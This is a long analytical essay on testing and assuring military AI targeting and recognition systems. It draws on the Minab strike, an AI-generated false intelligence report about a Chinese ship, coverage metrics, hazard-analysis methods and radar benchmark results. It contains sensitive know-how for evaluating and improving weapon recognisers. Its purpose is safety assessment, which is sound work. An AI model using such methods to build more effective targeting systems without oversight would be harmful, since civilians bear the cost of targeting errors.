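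But Bloomberg's sources listed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the causes. Outlook India reported in September 2026, in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, that Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

These accounts can be reconciled. People failed to update the record, and the available reporting does not establish that software decided by itself to attack a school. It is still unclear whether Maven's speed left reviewers too little time to catch the mistake. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Santoro argues that a person consulting the same database would have reached the same conclusion. That is surely true of a single lookup, but a slower process would have given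 people more chances to compare the entry with a recent photograph. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies current military tasks can speed up such errors.

In the classification above, the entry was inaccurate and the cause was neglect. It looked like any other entry, so it doesn't seem to have been misaligned, and a detector for unfamiliar inputs would have had nothing to flag. If Maven proposed or ranked the site because of that entry, the strike involved a data failure in an AI system. If officers took the site straight from the database, the strike involved an ordinary intelligence error of a kind that such a system would repeat.

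The death toll remains uncertain. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Santoro gives 165. Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives at least 175. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. The number 168 appears both as a total and as a count of children, which may explain some of the confusion.

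Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the later delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

### How errors cascade

When a drone mislabels a truck, the error may go no further, but in a decision-support system an error can spread because one program's output often becomes another's input. Holland Michel illustrated such "cascading effects" to Popular Science with a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers acting on the rating wouldn't necessarily know it was faulty and might have no time to check.

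An error of this kind nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran and stated that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

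Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the story relies on four anonymous sources. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

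The chatbot's mistake may not have been a data failure. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination, meaning that the model made up the conclusion, so the manifest and the intercepts could have been accurate. But for everyone who later read the report, the conclusion was inaccurate data in a format they were used to trusting. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets.

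Uncertainty can be lost when one program passes data to another. Suppose a drone's program estimates a 60 percent chance that a vehicle is a tank, and a second program estimates an 80 percent chance that any tank on that road belongs to an enemy reserve unit. The chance that the vehicle is a tank from that unit is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent. But if the first program passes on only the word "tank", the second will report an 80 percent chance that the vehicle belongs to the unit.

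Merging sources can also make one error look like several confirmations. Suppose an officer considers a site equally likely to be military or civilian, and then sees three sources call it military, each of which is right 90 percent of the time. If the sources are independent, the odds that the site is military are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, and the chance of a mistake is about 0.14 percent. If two of them copied the third, the officer's screen may look the same, but the odds are only 9 to 1 and the chance of a mistake is 10 percent, about 70 times higher.

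Connecting military databases spreads false reports as readily as corrections. In the Minab case, a connection could have carried the analyst's note from 2019 into the targeting database, but it would also have spread the report about the ship to more people. Some targeting experts hope for such connections, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and an automated check against public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* similarly argues that as a decision-support system takes in more data, it becomes more useful but also more exposed to enemies who corrupt data.

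Armies could reduce the risk by attaching to each item a record of where it came from, how old it is and which programs have processed it. An officer could then see that three confirmations come from one source, or that a chatbot drafted a report. Such a record helps only if someone reads it and has the time and authority to stop the operation. Officials stopped the boarding of the ship, but if CNN's sources are right, officials were warned about the age of the intelligence before Minab and went ahead anyway.

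## Listing the operating conditions a system will meet

A design team has to turn each category of data failure into operating conditions, meaning features of the target, scene or sensor that change the data, and then choose a few levels of each to test. If smoke may hide half a tank, for example, the team has to decide how thick the smoke should be in test flights, how high the drone should fly, and whether it matters if the tank's engine is running. American radar engineers drew up a list of operating conditions in the 1990s.

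### Standard and extended conditions

Synthetic-aperture radar builds an image from the echoes of pulses that an aircraft sends out as it flies past a scene. A tank appears in the image as a cluster of bright points. The cluster changes when the tank turns by a few degrees or swings its turret, so a recogniser trained on one view may fail on another. The Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition programme (MSTAR), which the research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded, therefore distinguished two kinds of operating conditions. Under standard operating conditions, the test images closely resemble the training images, while under extended operating conditions they differ in some important way.

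Keydel, Lee and Moore's *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (1996) is a tutorial that covers the extended conditions by category and uses synthetic images to show how each alters a target's radar signature. Target conditions include a different version of the same tank or a turned turret. Scene conditions include trees that hide part of the vehicle. Sensor conditions include the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar points down. This grouping helps a design team decide whom to ask, since an intelligence officer can supply the target conditions, a terrain specialist the scene conditions, and the manufacturer the sensor conditions.

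The public MSTAR images show ten types of vehicle from every side, including T-72 tanks and a D7 bulldozer. According to *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), a standard test uses the same individual vehicles as the training set, with the same serial numbers and configurations, and only the viewing angles differ. In extended tests, the depression angle changes much more, parts of the vehicle have moved, or the version is different, and accuracy falls, as the next section describes. An air force will rarely have trained its software on the particular tanks it meets in war, so most real targets belong under the extended conditions.

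"Standard" therefore means close to the training data, which may be far from what is common in battle. If all targets in Ukraine are camouflaged, as Matviyuk said, then camouflage is normal there but still an extended condition for any model trained on bare vehicles. Neither term has a fixed meaning. Researchers have since devised many more standard and extended setups from the same vehicles, and *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) notes that their algorithms can't be directly compared as a result. The list of conditions has also grown. In *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) expect a robust recogniser to withstand electronic jamming as well as changes in the target and its surroundings.

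### The operating envelope

A system's operating envelope is the set of operating conditions in which someone has approved it for use. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) gives the example of a flight envelope, the region on a chart of altitude against speed inside which an aircraft should work. The paper draws this region as an irregular hexagon. It is not a rectangle because an aircraft that flies safely at high altitude, and also at low speed, may stall if it does both at once. A drone's envelope can also exclude combinations of conditions that are safe separately. Suppose a drone works in fog at midday and in clear air with a low sun, but fails in fog at dawn. A manual that permits fog and low sun as separate conditions will let crews fly the drone when both are present.

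In work on driverless cars and AI for civil aircraft, the counterpart of the envelope is called an operational design domain. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes OpenODD, a road-vehicle standard that sorts conditions into scenery, environment and dynamic objects such as pedestrians. Under the standard, manufacturers must supply the domain and operators are responsible for staying inside it. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) uses vocabulary from driving standards for a system that looks for drones in the sky. Its listed attributes include the sun's position and the type of intruder.

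Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the domain is part of any performance claim, not a qualification to add afterwards. They write mainly about driverless cars, but the same holds for weapons. The drone's program scored 91.5 percent on one mix of clear and foggy frames and 70.5 percent on another, so either score is incomplete without the weather mix it was measured on.

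People in the field also need to be able to tell when conditions are outside the listed limits. A test plan can specify that smoke hides less than a fifth of the scene, but an operator watching a small screen can't measure that, so a limit like this protects the manufacturer more than the infantry.

### Guide words and control loops

Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s for chemical plants. A team picks one pipe on a diagram of the plant and one quantity, such as flow, then works through a fixed list of guide words: no flow, more flow, less flow, reverse flow. For each, the team asks what could cause it and what would follow. A machine learning team can apply the same method to a stream of data instead of a pipe.

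Suppose the tank-finding drone carries an infrared camera that shows warm objects as bright. The guide words might produce these entries for its video:

| Guide word | Deviation in the video | Condition to list |
|---|---|---|
| No | The tank does not show | Tank and ground at the same temperature |
| Less | The tank stands out less | Fog, rain or smoke |
| More | The scene has too many hot objects | Burning vehicles, rocks in the sun |
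| Part of | Only some of the tank shows | Nets, trees, a tank dug in up to its turret |
| As well as | Something extra appears | Decoys with heaters inside |
| Reverse | The tank is darker than the ground | A tank that has stood cold overnight |
| Other than | A different object appears | A combine harvester, a wreck |
| Late | Frames arrive after a delay | A drone turning fast as it marks the target |

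Most teams would think of fog and smoke without help, but fewer would think of a cold tank. If every tank in the thermal training images was bright, the recogniser may have learned to look for brightness and could miss a cold one. Using the word "reverse" as a prompt leads someone to ask about this case.

In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a team first names the losses it wants to prevent, such as the death of a farmer, and the dangerous states that could lead to them. It then diagrams who controls what. Here the operator commands the drone's software, the software steers the drone, and video and labels flow back to the operator. For each command, the team asks when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, the team works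 out how each of these could happen.

One condition to list is "similar vehicles cross after the link is lost". For example, an operator with a tank in view correctly gives the command "lock on to this vehicle". Jamming then cuts the link, and a truck of similar size passes in front of the tank. The software transfers its lock to the truck, and the operator can neither see this nor cancel the command.

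A team that applied the guide words only to the video would probably have missed this case, since every frame was sharp and arrived on time. An STPA team might have missed the cold tank, because it would have written "the software fails to recognise the tank" and had no prompt to ask about the temperature of the ground. In this example, HAZOP helps a team find conditions that spoil the picture, while STPA helps it find sequences of events in which a good picture still leads to a death. The example is invented, however, and showing how often each method finds what the other misses would take a trial with several teams and one real system.

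The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), which the Pentagon's testing office sponsored, includes a short STPA study of a drone whose AI must be able to hand over control safely. The team traced chains of events that begin with electronic attack, deceived sensors or failed communications and end in a loss, and suggested that testers start scenarios from points along these chains. The researchers call the study a rough sketch and report no measurements of how much the method finds.

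### From a list of conditions to data requirements

Failure mode and effects analysis starts from components. Each row of its table names a part, one way it can fail, the cause and the effect. The team then scores severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three. Reversed contrast might score 8, 5 and 9, which gives 360. Ice on the lens might score 8, 5 and 2, which gives 80, because the operator can see that the picture has gone white. This ranking is useful to a team that can run only a few test flights, but the likelihood score is its weak point because people often don't know how frequently a known unknown occurs. If the likelihood of reversed contrast could be anywhere from 2 to 9, its priority could be anywhere from 144 to 648. A team would do better to write down that range than to pick a number in the middle.

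A list of conditions doesn't yet tell anyone what images to collect. AMLAS, an assurance method for machine learning in autonomous systems from the University of York, has a stage for this. Developers write requirements for the data under the headings of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and they must justify in writing why data that met the requirements would be good enough. (The SMIRK pedestrian-braking safety case follows this method.) For the drone, the requirements might read:

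- Relevance: every image comes from the drone's own model of camera, at heights from which it will operate.
- Completeness: the images include tanks that are warmer than the ground, colder than it and at the same temperature, in each season.
- Accuracy: the box that a labeller draws around a tank includes the parts behind a net.
- Balance: tanks and trucks appear in similar numbers in each season.

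Without the balance requirement, a dataset could meet the other requirements with thousands of tanks and thousands of winter images but almost no tanks in winter. However, real roads have fewer tanks than trucks, so precision for tanks will be too high if it is measured on a dataset with equal numbers of each. Developers might train on balanced data, then test on both balanced data and a realistic mix.

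None of these methods supplies facts about the battlefield, so somebody has to interview the people who have been there. Useful questions are concrete, such as when the picture last misled the crew and what the enemy had changed that week. A drone crew might report that tanks now park beside burnt-out ones, which no guide word would suggest. But crews remember vivid cases better than dull ones, and although they discover false alarms when they look more closely, they may never learn about the tanks that the drone missed.

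### Counting pairs of conditions

Suppose the team has ten factors, such as season, time of day, smoke and height, each at three levels. Flying every combination would take 3^10 = 59,049 test flights. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, requires only that every pair of settings, such as "winter, heavy smoke", appear in at least one flight. Ten factors form 45 pairs of factors, each with 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of settings, for a total of 405. One flight fixes all ten factors and so covers 45 pairs of settings. Fifteen well-chosen flights can cover all 405. Nine would be enough only if no pair were repeated, which is impossible with ten factors. Covering every set of three settings takes at least 27 flights, because there are 3,240 such sets and one flight covers 120.

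Interactions matter because the danger often lies in a combination of conditions. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an accident in which a car's camera failed to recognise a white truck against its background. White trucks and bright skies are each common on their own. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures in ordinary software. This is less clear for learned models, which may depend on many features of an image at once.

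The same counting can measure a dataset. If D_t is the set of t-way combinations of settings that appear in dataset D, and U_t is the set of all valid ones, then combinatorial coverage is

CC_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|.

*Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) gives a small example with an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl, each described by whether it has hair, bears live young, and lives in the ocean or the woods. These three attributes allow 12 possible pairs of values, and 10 appear among the four animals, so coverage is 83 percent. The first missing pair is an animal with hair that does not bear live young, such as a platypus. The second is an ocean animal that does not bear live young, such as most fish. The formula counts both gaps equally, though a model deployed at sea would encounter the second constantly and the first hardly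 ever.

The percentage can also be high when whole conditions are missing. Suppose every training image for the drone shows summer and daylight, while the other eight factors vary freely. The images still contain 301 of the 405 pairs, or 74 percent, but none was taken in winter or at night. A tester should therefore read the list of missing pairs as well as the score.

*M³-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, points out that the score also depends on how the team divides conditions into factors. Suppose there are three kinds of smoke, each at three thicknesses, and three kinds of net, each covering three different shares of the tank. If the team treats smoke as one factor with nine levels and nets as another, covering every pair takes 81 flights. If it treats kind of smoke, thickness, kind of net and share covered as four factors with three levels each, covering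 every pair takes nine. The team can report 100 percent pairwise coverage in both cases, although the first tests nine times as many combinations.

### Comparing the training data with the field

An army needs to know less about all possible pairs than about those it will meet. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure for comparing two datasets directly. If T is the operational data and S the training data, set-difference combinatorial coverage is

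SDCC_t(T \ S) = |T_t \ S_t| / |T_t|,

the share of combinations in the operational data that the training data lack. If images from the field contain 300 pairs of settings and 36 of these never appear in training, the value is 0.12. Zero means that training contained every pair, and one means that it contained none.

Their best-known experiment used satellite images of places in California, some with aircraft and some without. A model trained on images from the south lost accuracy on images from the north, while a model trained on the north did equally well on the south. Coverage might explain the difference. Dataset size does not, because the southern dataset was about twice as large, with 21,151 images against 10,849, according to the abstract of *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in slides with the same title as Cody and colleagues' paper,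 report that the northern images contained 98 percent of the southern pairs, but the southern images contained only 88 percent of the northern pairs. The model did worse where it met more unfamiliar pairs. The abstract concludes that the measure could have predicted the result. But this is one pair of datasets, and a random guess about the direction would have had a 50 percent chance of being right.

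Cody and colleagues ran a larger test on handwritten digits. They trained a network on upright digits and tested it on digits turned by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and which of 25 regions it falls into when another network compresses it. All figures below are percentages:

| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs missing from the test | Test pairs missing from training | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
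|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95 | 4 | 7 | 96 | 81 |
| 30° | 75 | 6 | 5 | 76 | 51 |
| 45° | 44 | 9 | 10 | 49 | 18 |
| 60° | 27 | 15 | 7 | 31 | 10 |
| 75° | 20 | 25 | 7 | 24 | 9 |
| 90° | 17 | 28 | 9 | 21 | 9 |

As accuracy falls, the share of training pairs missing from the test rises steadily. Cody and colleagues present this as a rebuttal of earlier critics, who had found no correlation between coverage and errors on natural images. But an army deciding whether to deploy a model would look at the share of test pairs missing from training, which hardly changes. It is 7 percent both at 15 degrees, where the model is right 95 percent of the time, and at 75 degrees, where it is right 20 percent of the time. In California, the share of test pairs missing from training did match the drop in accuracy, and the share of training pairs missing from the test would have given the wrong prediction,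 so the two experiments do not support the same use of the measure.

The comparison of individual images is more convincing. At every angle, the model did much worse on uncovered images, meaning those that contain at least one pair absent from training. The measure can therefore help testers pick hard cases, but it can't certify that covered images are easy, since at 45 degrees the model misread about half of those too. Two of the factors also depend on knowing the correct digit, so testers couldn't use the measure to sort unlabelled images from the field.

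The experiment also shows what happens when a team leaves a factor off its list. Nobody listed rotation itself. Only the compressed region changed much as the digits turned, and when the researchers left that factor out, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared. A team that had listed only digit, loop and ink would still have had a precise coverage figure, but it would have been unrelated to the errors. (Searching for conditions that nobody has listed needs other methods, which a later section covers.)

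Filling the gaps has had mixed results. Lanus and Freeman report that retraining a model with a few images from the new setting that contained missing pairs raised accuracy more than retraining it with the same number of random images. With the digits, adding uncovered images to a random sample made retraining less effective, while adding images from the same regions as the uncovered ones helped. A likely reason is that many uncovered images were unusual, and a model trained mainly on unusual images gets worse at ordinary ones.

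### Choosing factors and levels

A team can test which factors belong on the list. Lanus and Freeman describe a method in which researchers train several models, each with one setting or combination of settings left out of its training data, keep everything else the same, and test every model on one set of images that contains them all. With labelled satellite images of aircraft, image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both precision and recall, and season affected only recall. The satellite's angle from the vertical had no detectable effect on either, but this result does not apply to drones, which can view a target from a far wider range of angles. The season result is also weak, because its p-value in the slides is 0.038, and even if no factor mattered, ten such comparisons would have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

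Levels are harder to choose. Researchers at the Acquisition Innovation Research Center maintain CODEX, a coverage tool that grew out of code written for Project Maven, and the center admits that it is not always clear how to divide a continuous quantity into bins. If a team records the sun only as "day" or "night", a test in midday fog will mark all daytime fog as covered, and the team will miss the failure at dawn. Narrower bins would expose it, but they multiply the number of combinations.

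*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, by Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center, shows how quickly combinations of conditions multiply. It examines a neural network that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The network has only five inputs, but dividing their values into bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers cut this to 192,000 by ignoring the network's previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level. They then used physics to remove cases that could not end in a collision. For example, a vertical gap of 100 feet counts as a near miss, and the aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. Ten seconds before the closest approach, it can therefore reach a near miss only from a gap of about 630 feet or less, so they dropped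 larger gaps at that point. Removing all such cases left 76,416 combinations. Nearly two million rows of existing simulation data covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62 percent.

The simulations were not designed for coverage, so the low figure is not a criticism of the network. The cuts deserve more scrutiny. By far the larger one is based on the assumption of level flight, which holds for the simulations but not for every real aircraft. The researchers also removed cases in which the two aircraft are already moving apart, though a wrong instruction to climb could bring them back together. Each cut is a claim that nothing dangerous happens in the part removed, and a reviewer should check that claim as carefully as a test result. Stefani and colleagues warn that one scenario is enough to mark a bin as covered, so coverage shows that someone tested the region but not that the network behaved correctly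 there.

A dataset can fill most of its bins and still have the wrong proportions. In a companion paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found data in 89.65 percent of the bins for relative altitude. But most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the expected distribution spread over 2,800 feet either way. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch, was 1.04, and the researchers count 0.5 or more as a failure. By another measure, Cramér's V, the same data were "good". European aviation regulators ask for data that are both complete and representative but set no thresholds for either, so the choice of measure can decide whether a dataset passes. The expected distribution was also an assumption, based on expert knowledge. Armies are in a worse position because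 they seldom know the operational profile (how often each condition will occur), and the enemy can change it.

Despite these weaknesses, a commander can act on a list of gaps. Lanus, Lee and Freeman describe a sponsor who has a model trained in the desert and an upcoming mission in the Arctic. The sponsor can use the model if its training data cover Arctic conditions well enough, or switch to another model whose data cover them better. Otherwise, the sponsor can collect images of the missing combinations and retrain, or deploy the model anyway and alert a person whenever it encounters one of those combinations. The CODEX researchers found that models' performance varied more on combinations missing from their training data, which supports using such an alert. The alert will work only if something on board can recognise the listed conditions, including those missing from the model's training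 data, such as snow.

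## Stress testing under degraded and unfamiliar conditions

A stress test measures how a model behaves as conditions get worse, whereas a coverage figure shows only which conditions a test contains. Testers make one condition steadily more severe, record performance at each step, and plot the results as a curve. For the tank-finding drone, severity might be the share of each vehicle that smoke hides. For decision-support software, it might be the share of units that have not reported, or the age of the target list.

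### Reading a stress curve

Suppose testers try two recognisers on the same vehicles at five levels of smoke and get these results, all in percent:

| Share of vehicle hidden | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser A, correct labels | 90 | 82 | 73 | 64 | 55 |
| Recogniser A, average confidence | 91 | 83 | 75 | 66 | 57 |
| Recogniser B, correct labels | 95 | 95 | 94 | 50 | 30 |
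| Recogniser B, average confidence | 95 | 95 | 94 | 92 | 90 |

A and B are each right about 73 percent of the time across the five smoke levels, so a single score would rank them equal. A's accuracy declines gradually, which lets a commander decide how much smoke is too much. B is more accurate in light smoke, but its accuracy drops sharply somewhere between 40 and 60 percent. B's operating envelope should end at 40 percent until testers have tried 50 and then, depending on the result, 45 or 55, which would locate the drop to within five points.

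Once B's accuracy collapses, its errors are also harder to catch, because its confidence hardly falls. If the software hands a case to the operator whenever confidence drops below 70 percent, A will hand over many cases in heavy smoke and B will hand over few. The missile recogniser in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* also stayed confident when it was mostly wrong. But that result comes from only one changed set-up, so it can't show whether accuracy fell gradually or suddenly as conditions changed.

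Testers need enough images at each level. With 100 vehicles per level, a system with a true rate of 80 percent can score about 8 points higher or lower by chance, so any one of A's steps might be luck, but B's fall of 44 points is too large to be.

A curve doesn't depend on how common smoke is, so if the enemy starts burning tyres every morning, the commander can combine the same curve with a new estimate of the smoke.

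### The ATRNet-STAR radar benchmark

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a large public stress test for radar recognisers. The team, from China's National University of Defense Technology, flew a drone-mounted radar around parked vehicles of 40 types in five scenes. The radar pointed down at four depression angles, used two frequency bands (X and Ku), and recorded four polarisations, the combinations of horizontal and vertical waves that a radar can send and receive. The project took nearly two years.

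The benchmark compares matched conditions with extended ones, a distinction American radar engineers drew in the 1990s. In each extended setting, the team trained models on part of a condition's range and tested them on the rest. The results below are for SARATR-X, which the same laboratory had first trained on a large collection of other radar images. Random guessing among 40 types would score 2.5 percent.

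| What differs between training and test | Training images | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 68,091 | 96.4 |
| Band (X, then Ku) | 27,711 | 89.2 |
| Polarisation (one, then the other three) | 24,361 | 84.6 |
| Depression angle (15°, then 30°, 45° and 60°) | 24,361 | 39.9 |
| Side of the vehicle (one sixth of the circle, then the rest) | 18,636 | 26.4 |
| Scene (sandstone and bare soil, then city, factory and woodland) | 19,584 | 19.5 |

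Changing the radar settings reduced performance much less than changing the viewpoint or surroundings. This is a problem for an air force because it can choose its radar's band and polarisation, but the enemy strongly influences where vehicles park and which way they face.

A buyer who compared only matched scores would also have picked the worse model for a city. HDANet, another of the laboratory's models, scored 89.1 percent in matched conditions, 7 points below SARATR-X, but 33.6 percent in the complex scenes, 14 points above it.

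### How much of each drop is due to the change

The training sets differ in size, so some of these drops reflect a shortage of data as well as a shift in conditions. In a later study, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) retrained SARATR-X for matched conditions with only 28,800 images, and it scored 91.3 percent. SARATR-X scored 89.2 percent in the band setting, which has slightly fewer images. About five of the seven points it seemed to lose when the band changed may therefore come from having less data. This estimate is rough because the training recipes also differed.

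Having less training data cannot explain most of the drop in score for complex scenes. In another matched setting, Liu and colleagues trained SARATR-X on only 18,071 images, and it scored 85.2 percent even though the addition of the ten MSTAR vehicles meant it had to distinguish 50 types. In new scenes it scored 19.5 percent, with slightly more training images and fewer types. Less data might therefore explain about a dozen points of the 77-point drop.

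The cleanest comparison is between polarisation and depression angle. The benchmark lists 24,361 training images for each, so the amount of data cannot explain the 45-point difference between their scores. (By Shaya's count, the public release contains only 22,520 images at 15 degrees, so the listed figure for depression may be a mistake, but a difference of 1,841 images is too small to matter here.) However, the polarisation test is probably easy, because the radar recorded all four polarisations on the same flights. A test image therefore often shows the same vehicle, on the same spot, from the same direction as a training image. A test with a different polarisation on a new flight over new ground would be harder.

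A similar doubt applies to the 96.4 percent score from the matched setting, which uses a random split. Shaya warns that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and that a random split puts them in both the training and test sets. The score may therefore be somewhat inflated.

### What happens as the angle grows

Depression angle is the only condition in the benchmark with several levels of severity. After training at 15 degrees, SARATR-X scored 58.1 percent at 30 degrees, 41.2 percent at 45 and 20.5 percent at 60. The decline looks steady past 30 degrees, but the results don't show what happens between 15 and 30. On MSTAR, models trained at 17 degrees and tested at 15 score about 99 percent, so a two-degree gap barely lowers scores there. The losses become serious somewhere between a two-degree gap and a fifteen-degree gap, and they could do so gradually or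 suddenly.

Shaya repeated the angle test with a different network, ConvNeXt, training it on the same number of images each time. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 percent when it was 30 degrees away and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. For a test at 45 degrees, training only on images taken at 30 degrees gave 71 percent accuracy, while splitting the images between 15 and 30 degrees gave 64 percent, because fewer of them came from the angle closest to the test.

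Shaya concludes that accuracy depends largely on the size of the gap. The averages support this, but scores in tests with a 15-degree gap ranged from 37 to 73 percent. Accuracy was 71 percent going from 30 degrees to 45, but only 42 percent going from 45 to 60. An army that measured severity only in degrees would set the wrong limits for steep angles.

The results for different sides of the vehicle are even stranger. Liu and colleagues trained on views between 0 and 60 degrees around the vehicle. SARATR-X then scored 28.9 percent on views between 60 and 120 degrees, 12.3 percent between 240 and 300, and 46.7 percent between 300 and 360. The first and last of these ranges both border the training views, but the last was much easier. This is probably because vehicles are nearly symmetrical, so a view from 330 degrees is close to a mirror image of one from 30. Testers should therefore order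 their levels by how much the data change, which may not match how much the test setting changes.

An air force usually has pictures of most vehicles at most angles, with some gaps. Shaya imitated this by training at 15 and 60 degrees but withholding the 60-degree images of ten types at a time. Accuracy on those types at 60 degrees was 9 percent, compared with 22 percent when no type had 60-degree training images, so adding images of the other thirty types lowered accuracy on the withheld ten. The network labeled nearly 90 percent of the ten types' images as one of the thirty. Accuracy on the thirty was a reasonable 69 percent, so a tester who sampled mostly from them would have thought the network competent at that angle.

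Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, but the experiment counted labels and did not measure confidence. Liu and colleagues also report only accuracy. Neither study shows whether a confidence threshold would have caught the errors, so anyone repeating them for a military model should record both accuracy and confidence curves.

### What happens in a new scene

SARATR-X did worst in woodland, where it was right 2.7 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. This number calls for caution because the woodland images make up only about 5 percent of the test and include just 11 of the 40 types. Woodland accuracy also depends heavily on training. ConvNeXt got 4.2 percent in the benchmark, while Shaya's version of it got 20.0 percent. Both are far too low to use, but a drop to 20 percent may need a different remedy than a drop to chance.

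Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to background clutter, and Shaya tested this by blanking the vehicle out of every image. In matched conditions, ConvNeXt could still name the missing vehicle 63 percent of the time because it had learned which backgrounds went with which vehicles. In new scenes that knowledge did not help, and the network named the missing vehicle only 7 percent of the time. The new backgrounds also lowered its accuracy when the vehicle was visible, from 30.8 percent when it saw only the vehicle to 22.8 percent on whole images.

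So background shortcuts are real, but removing them recovered only 8 points of a 74-point fall. Some background remained, because the visible square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle fills about 45. Most of the remaining loss probably comes from changes to the vehicle's own echoes when a building puts it in shadow or a tree overlaps it. The spacing of the views seems to matter little. The radar viewed vehicles every 5 degrees around the circle in the city and every 30 degrees on the sandstone where most of the training took place, but SARATR-X did no better at the factory than in the city, even though the factory spacing was also 30 degrees.

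### Cars and trucks instead of tanks

All 40 vehicles are civilian: 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special vehicles. Nobody hid them under nets or dug them in, and the crews flew mostly at night, in light wind and without rain or snow. A battlefield would be harder in these respects.

The military task may be easier than the benchmark in another respect. Telling one minivan from a rival maker's is harder than telling a tank from a truck, and confusing two minivans might not matter to an army. Testers who adapt the benchmark should therefore group errors by consequence. A model that identifies the exact vehicle type 40 percent of the time could be right far more often about whether the vehicle is a bus, but the published overall scores do not show whether it is. Testers should not use the absolute scores to estimate how a weapon will perform. The order of the factors, with viewpoint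 and scene far ahead of band and polarisation, is more likely to carry over because it depends on how radar echoes form.

### Real and simulated degradation

Collecting images in real bad conditions is slow, so testers often use software to degrade clean images by adding random noise, blurring the picture or blanking out a patch. This is cheap, repeatable and exact. A tester can blank out 10, 11 or 12 percent of a tank, which is not possible with a smoke generator. Testers can therefore locate a sudden drop in the model's performance far more precisely than test flights allow.

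Liu and colleagues deliberately left such tests out of their benchmark. Researchers usually simulate occlusion in radar images by setting some pixels to zero, but real occlusion looks different. A building can cast a radar shadow over part of a truck and weaken its echo, while a tree can add bright points that do not belong to the truck. These points appear because radar sorts echoes by the distance they have travelled. If the top of a tree is exactly as far from the antenna as a truck parked in front of the tree, both echoes land on the same spot. Setting pixels to zero reproduces some of the shadow's effect but does not add the bright points.

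Fog also obscures distant objects more than near ones in ordinary camera images. The contrast between an object and its surroundings falls with distance d roughly as e^(−βd), where β depends on how thick the fog is. When visibility is about a kilometre, β is about 3 per kilometre, so a tank 200 metres away keeps 55 percent of its contrast and one 800 metres away keeps 9 percent. Software that simulates fog by fading the whole frame equally makes the near tank too hard to see and the far one too easy.

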